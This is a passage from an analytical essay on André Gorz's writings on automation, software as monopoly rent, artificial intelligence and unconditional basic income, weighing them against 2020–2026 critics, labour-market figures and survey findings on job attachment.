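In 2020, Jason Smith and the economic historian Aaron Benanav each published a book that questioned whether machines were replacing workers as fast as writers on automation supposed. Smith's argument about low-paid services is also relevant to Gorz's forecast. Benanav agrees that the economy offers too few good jobs, but attributes this mainly to slow economic growth.

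Jobs can become scarcer even when machines are saving labour more slowly than before, because the change in total hours worked is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of output per hour. If output grows by 4 per cent a year and output per hour by 3 per cent, total hours rise by 1 per cent. If the two rates then fall to 1 per cent and 2 per cent, total hours shrink by 1 per cent a year.

Smith's point that displaced workers can hold back automation applies to the warehouse example. People who have lost factory jobs compete for warehouse work and keep the wage at 12 euros, so nobody buys the 15-euro machine. According to Granter and Aroles, Smith also complains that writers stretch the word "automation" to cover smartphones and ride-hailing apps, which save little labour.

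Srnicek and Williams had already conceded part of this. They thought it highly likely that low wages were discouraging investment in machines, and reported that fewer than one in ten American companies that could benefit from industrial robots had adopted them. They also expected growth to stay slow. This is one reason they made full automation a political demand, and Smith's argument gives them a further reason to raise wages. His argument does more damage to their forecast that the newest machines would "decimate" low-paid, low-skilled jobs, because cheap labour competes best with machines in those jobs.

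Mason's theory of long waves of growth also allows for the problem. Parker, reviewing *Postcapitalism*, explains that in the declining phase of a wave, employers look for the cheapest way out of each crisis and attack wages and working conditions. The problem is more serious for Bastani's argument, because abundance for everyone depends on output per hour rising quickly.

Gorz's account of the past still holds despite the objection. His West German figures for 1955 to 1985 imply that output grew by just under 4 per cent a year and output per hour by just under 5 per cent, so rapid labour saving did accompany the fall in hours. The objection does weaken his assumption that the same process would continue at a similar pace.

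It also creates a difficulty for his programme, because Gorz expected rising productivity to make shorter hours possible. To cut total hours by 30 per cent without producing less, a society needs output per hour to rise by about 43 per cent. At the West German pace this takes less than eight years, but at 1 per cent a year it takes about thirty-six. A government could share out the existing work sooner, but full-time workers would then have to give up some of their present income.

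## Gorz in arguments about AI, jobs, income and meaning, 2020–2026

Slow growth in output per hour makes Gorz's programme expensive, but his last long theoretical work gave a reason to expect much larger labour savings. In *L'immatériel*, Gorz (2003) argued that knowledge had become the main productive force and that software lets it replace workers at almost no extra cost. Gallimard reissued the book in 2026 with a preface by Christophe Fourel and Cédric Vilani. Seagull Books' page for the English edition, *The Immaterial*, describes the alternative Gorz wanted as an economy of pooled resources in which knowledge is humanity's common property.

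### Knowledge as a source of rent

Gorz distinguished formal knowledge, which people can write down and pass on, from know-how, which exists only in practice. Someone can know every grammar rule of a language and still be unable to speak it. He thought employers increasingly depended on know-how such as judgement and the ability to cooperate, which people develop largely outside work, in team sports, music or arguments. Hours are a poor measure of such work. One of his examples is a scheme the union at Volkswagen accepted in 2002 for a new plant with 5,000 workers. The company would pay 2,500 euros a month for a fixed volume of output, with deductions for missing the target, bonuses for exceeding it and no set hours.

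Formal knowledge also matters because firms can turn it into software. Suppose a program takes 10,000 hours to write and saves 500 hours a year in each of 1,000 firms. In its first year it saves 500,000 hours, fifty times as many as it took to write, and another thousand firms can use it for little more than the price of a copy. Gorz concluded that software destroys far more "value" than it creates. He meant exchange value, which he expected to fall as products required less paid labour.

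A company that sells such a program has to stop the program's own price from falling too. Gorz quoted the economist Enzo Rullani, who argued that knowledge has exchange value only while someone can limit its spread, such as through patents, copyright or licences. This scarcity is artificial, and Gorz called the income from it a monopoly rent. He added that a company does not need to own the knowledge if it owns the means of access to it.

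Gorz was writing about the software of his time, so applying his account to present-day AI is an inference. Part of it fits well. A large language model costs a great deal to train but little to copy, so a developer can earn money by keeping the finished model private and charging for access. But every answer uses chips and electricity, so running the model is far from free. Owners of data centres can therefore charge for scarce machines as well as for knowledge, and AI would still cost money to use even if every model were public property.

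Gorz hoped that programmers who wrote and shared free software would resist these monopolies. Granter and Aroles, drawing on Kang's 2023 paper about AI and Gorz's later works, find this hope somewhat optimistic now that large companies control so much of the web. They also point out that workers at fashionable digital firms such as Kickstarter and Bandcamp have formed unions, which Gorz had expected such workers to leave behind.

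### What Gorz wrote about AI

The last chapter of *L'immatériel* deals with artificial intelligence and artificial life. Gorz began with the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 and proposed that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. He accepted that they had shown machines could solve practically any problem once someone had translated it into the machine's terms. But he objected that they never asked who chooses the problem, or why it matters. Human beings pursue goals because they get hungry, feel afraid and want affection. Gorz thought that intelligence grows out of these needs, and that no one could write them into a program.

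The roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined minds that left their bodies and lived on in computers. Gorz argued that a mind without a body would want nothing and so have no reason to act. He believed that some AI researchers had discovered this for themselves and had therefore turned to building artificial bodies and artificial life. He said it did not matter whether their plans were feasible. He cared about the wish behind them, which he saw as a wish to escape nature altogether. He thought this wish suited companies that hoped to replace what nature provides free with goods they could sell.

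Advances in AI have made one of Gorz's technical claims outdated. He wrote that machines could interpret information only if someone had unambiguously defined the connections of meaning in advance. Language models learn those connections from examples and handle vague requests that nobody anticipated.

His point about needs and goals is harder to settle, but it matters little for employment. If an insurance company replaces its claims handlers with AI, the company supplies the goal, so the system can do the job without wanting anything. Gorz's analysis of software is therefore more useful than his chapter on AI for thinking about the future of jobs.

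The French economist Jean-Marie Harribey criticises the chapter's hostility to science. In *Gorz contre lui-même ?* (2026), a review of the new edition, he asks whether Gorz's ecological criticism would be possible without climate scientists' reports. Fourel and Vilani anticipate this objection in their preface, arguing that Gorz opposed the misuse of science rather than science itself. Harribey thinks this distinction is not obvious from what Gorz wrote.

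### Jobs: the gig economy and the figures for 2026

Granter and Aroles credit Gorz with anticipating much of the gig economy. In 1988 he already listed food delivery arranged through digital networks among the jobs of the new servants. Companies such as Deliveroo and DoorDash now connect customers with couriers, who bear the risk that no orders come in. In *L'immatériel*, Gorz extended his description to freelancers who nominally run their own businesses. He observed that most depend on one or a few large companies and alternate between overwork and unemployment.

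But in *Farewell* he had also predicted that automation would largely eliminate casual jobs "in the not too distant future". The spread of delivery work therefore supports his description of these jobs but contradicts his forecast. Granter and Aroles conclude that the end of work is not in sight, but they still find the idea useful as a standard for judging how societies organise work today. Gorz described the purpose of utopias in the same way.

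They also regret that current debates give Gorz so little attention, but they identify Mason as an exception. They report that in *Postcapitalism* he calls Gorz a "beautiful troublemaker" who had "glimpsed the future". This is better evidence that Gorz influenced Mason than the similarity between the two men's views on the working class.

The American labour market of late 2026 does not match Gorz's 1980 prediction that growth would not restore full employment. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent for November. Gorz could object that he meant secure, full-time jobs, whereas the official figures count anyone who worked for pay for even one hour in the survey week. This is a fair point about the quality of jobs, but it does not support his forecast that machines would leave too little work to go round, since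 a country that had lost most of its need for labour would struggle to find even poor jobs for 96 per cent of its labour force.

Losses among particular groups can occur even when the overall rate is low. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This does not mean that AI has destroyed 19 per cent of young people's jobs, because some who would have entered the exposed occupations may have found work elsewhere, and a gap between two groups is not enough to establish its cause.

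The gap fits Gorz's account of who loses when employers need less labour. He expected firms to keep a core of permanent staff and shut other people out, which a company can do without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer beginners. But the study is about access to certain occupations, while his forecast was about the total amount of work. That forecast would start to look more plausible if the gap spread to older workers and they could not find other jobs.

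Benanav and Smith's explanations of why jobs can be bad or scarce even without rapid automation also apply here. A young person may struggle to find a good job because the economy is growing slowly, regardless of what AI can do.

### An income that rewards nothing

Gorz had supported an unconditional income since 1997, and in *L'immatériel* he argued that it must not demand or reward anything. He rejected the argument, as he had in his 1998 interview, that it should pay people for activities outside work that make them more productive.

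Gorz called this a trap, because if the income pays for people's contribution to production, whoever pays can reasonably ask for a better contribution. If a woman spends her evenings studying philosophy, an employers' representative could object that the economy needs technicians. Gorz recalled that Denis Kessler, vice-president of the French employers' federation, had expressed surprise on television that the economy should finance philosophy degrees when companies lacked employable staff.

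Gorz had already objected that Rifkin's plan would turn volunteering into a kind of job, and paying people for creating social ties would do the same. He found a better argument in a 1998 text by AC!, a French movement of the unemployed. The text starts with the unpaid social wealth that unemployed people produce, but then treats the income as a means of doing more rewarding things. Gorz wanted to reverse the usual order in this way, giving people the income first so that they would be free to create things that nobody could price.

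Gorz did not entirely give up the idea of a common contribution. He wrote that everyone helps make the economy productive in ways no one can measure, and that a guaranteed income amounts to sharing part of what people produce in common. On this view, society has something to share because everyone contributes, but no one's payment depends on what they did.

### Harribey's objection

Harribey accepts Gorz's warning about the trap but thinks Gorz falls into another one. Harribey starts from the fact that a basic income is paid in money. An activity can generate a money income, he says, only if society validates it. Customers can do this by buying the product, or a political decision can establish in advance that the work is worth paying for, as when a government employs teachers.

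Gorz wants the income to make room for activities that produce nothing anyone can sell. He also holds that work and value, as economic categories, exist only in commodity production. Harribey thinks this leaves out public services. He attributes the same restriction to several other schools, including the "critique of value", a Marxist current that influenced Gorz late in life. According to *Le dernier Gorz et la Critique de la valeur*, Gorz said this current had helped him grasp the full extent of capitalism's domination.

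Harribey concludes that without market production or paid public work, nothing would generate the income.

This objection isn't decisive, because the passage Harribey quotes is about restricting the sphere of economic value, not abolishing all paid production at once. A smaller sphere can still pay for activities outside it. State pensions already work this way. Taxes on other people's work fund them, so nobody has to validate what a pensioner grows in the garden.

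Harribey's argument does imply a limit on how far paid production can shrink. Suppose a country's paid economy produces 100 billion euros a year and a 30 per cent tax yields 30 billion for a basic income. If people leave their jobs for free activities and output falls to 80 billion, the same tax yields only 24 billion. The government must raise the rate to 37.5 per cent to keep the total at 30 billion, and the higher rate may encourage more people to leave.

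Automation could loosen this limit, since the tax depends on output rather than hours worked. If machines allowed a tenth of the workforce to produce the same 100 billion euros' worth of goods, a 30 per cent tax would still raise 30 billion. More of it would have to come from profits, because companies would pay less in wages. So a sector that employs few people can finance a basic income for many if its output remains large and the government can tax its owners.

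Harribey would question this, because his labour theory of value treats monopoly rents as a share of value that workers have created somewhere. On that theory, an economy with very little labour would have very little value to distribute. But a basic income has to buy goods such as food and housing, which meet people's needs whether or not workers produced them. If the goods exist and the state can claim a share of the proceeds, the theory does not rule out distributing that share as a basic income.

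Falling prices pose a more practical problem, which comes from Gorz's own theory. If every price halved, the tax would raise half as much money but each euro would buy twice as much, so recipients would lose nothing. But prices will not all fall together. Automation might make software and clothing almost free while leaving land and nursing expensive. The government would then lose revenue from the cheap goods and still have to provide enough for rent and care. It could tax land more heavily, or tax the companies that keep prices high through patents and control of access. In the second case, the basic income would depend on the monopolies that Gorz wanted to abolish.

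Gorz had another answer, a special "consumption money", which he traced to proposals by Jacques Duboin in the 1930s. The state would create and distribute it according to political criteria. Gorz thought it would not cause inflation, because it would expire quickly and circulate only within limits. He thought governments would very likely introduce something similar within twenty years, at first under other names.

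This explains where the money would come from, and a parliament that issued it would be making the kind of political decision that Harribey asks for. But issuing the money cannot guarantee that there will be enough goods to buy. If the state issues vouchers for 100 loaves and bakers make 80, some people will go without bread, however soon the vouchers expire. Gorz's proposal still depends on an economy that produces enough, which was also Gourevitch's point about basic income.

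Harribey doubts that such an economy is close. He observes that the number of wage workers worldwide is rising and that productivity has almost stopped growing. Faster progress in AI could make productivity grow faster. Until it does, his objection is more a reason to limit the size of a basic income than a refutation of the idea.

### Can free activity replace a job?

Working Library's *Exit strategy* applies *Reclaiming Work* directly to AI and office jobs. It notes that Gorz wrote long before today's promises to eliminate millions of jobs, and uses his distinction between work as a job and work as making something. On this view, AI threatens the first kind, and much office work had stopped being creative before AI arrived.

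Michał Krzykawski, of the University of Silesia, uses Gorz for a similar purpose but wants to keep the word "work" for activity outside employment. In *Energia, praca i walka z entropią* (2022), he credits Gorz as the first to notice, four decades earlier, that automation fundamentally changes the meaning of work. He then develops the ideas of the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who thought work should mean activity that counters entropy, the tendency of living things and institutions to run down. Krzykawski argues that automation could be a new beginning for work in this sense if society also shares the gains.

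Céline Marty, a French philosopher who studies Gorz, focuses more on what people need to use their time well. In April 2026, Green European Journal asked her about Gorz's distinction between free time and "liberated time", which people use independently of capitalism's demands. She said that around a quarter of people in France do voluntary or community work, and that many find it hard to continue once they start a job. She thinks shorter working hours would help, but she also wants public money for libraries, swimming pools, theatres and sports clubs. She expects that without them, online companies will fill the time with advertising and shopping.

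Marty values Gorz for linking the criticism of work to ecology, and presents working less as an attractive route to degrowth. She does not base this case on AI, so it would still hold if AI destroyed few jobs.

Other writers reach similar conclusions without relying on Gorz. Lamy (2026) argues in *L'IA et la fin de la « valeur travail »* that the link between work and dignity is a fairly recent product of history and that societies could learn to honour other activities. He draws on Hannah Arendt and Max Weber and does not cite Gorz, so his paper is not evidence of Gorz's influence.

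Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, which provides a way to test the claim that free activity can replace a job. Google DeepMind, where he works, supported the study. His abstract does not mention Gorz, and he presents the study as a contribution to economics and political science, so it is best treated as independent evidence.

Only 26 per cent of the workers were attached to their jobs mainly for pay and benefits. A third valued the work for its own sake, 23 per cent valued the company and sense of community, and 17 per cent valued the status. These proportions hardly varied with income or between manual and office workers. The findings are hard to reconcile with Gorz's view that most heteronomous work offered little chance of self-fulfilment, or with the assumption that only professionals would miss their jobs.

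Still, most people, including many who like their job, would leave it for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. The median worker who was attached mainly to pay would leave for 70 per cent of their salary, and the median worker who valued the job for its own sake would leave for 80 per cent. The gap shrank to between two and six percentage points once Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and other differences.

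A basic income, however, would be the same amount for everyone. A payment of 1,000 euros a month would replace 80 per cent of a salary of 1,250 euros but only a third of a salary of 3,000. Low-paid workers would find it much easier to leave their jobs, which is what Gorz wanted for people in the servant economy.

A fifth of workers would stay in their jobs even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary, as would 21 per cent of those on low incomes. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI causes large job losses, but might not compensate people for everything they lose.

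Gorz would have agreed that money alone is not enough, and another of Jacobs's findings supports Gorz's belief that people would look for something to do. Jacobs asked people what they would do if they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do their current job. Those attached to work for non-monetary reasons, who would lose the most without their jobs, were more likely to choose volunteering or activities resembling work.

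They were saying what they would do in an imagined situation, so their answers do not show whether the replacement would satisfy them. Some benefits of a job are probably easier to replace than others. A choir or a sports club can provide company and regular meetings, which is a good argument for the places Marty wants to fund. Status is harder to replace because it depends on what other people respect. Kandiyali's concern about being useful to strangers would also remain if people volunteered only among friends.

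Gorz's defenders could reply that people value jobs so highly because they grew up in a society organised around them. Lamy's history makes this plausible, and attitudes may change over a generation or two. But that would be too slow to help a worker who loses a job to AI next year and misses it.
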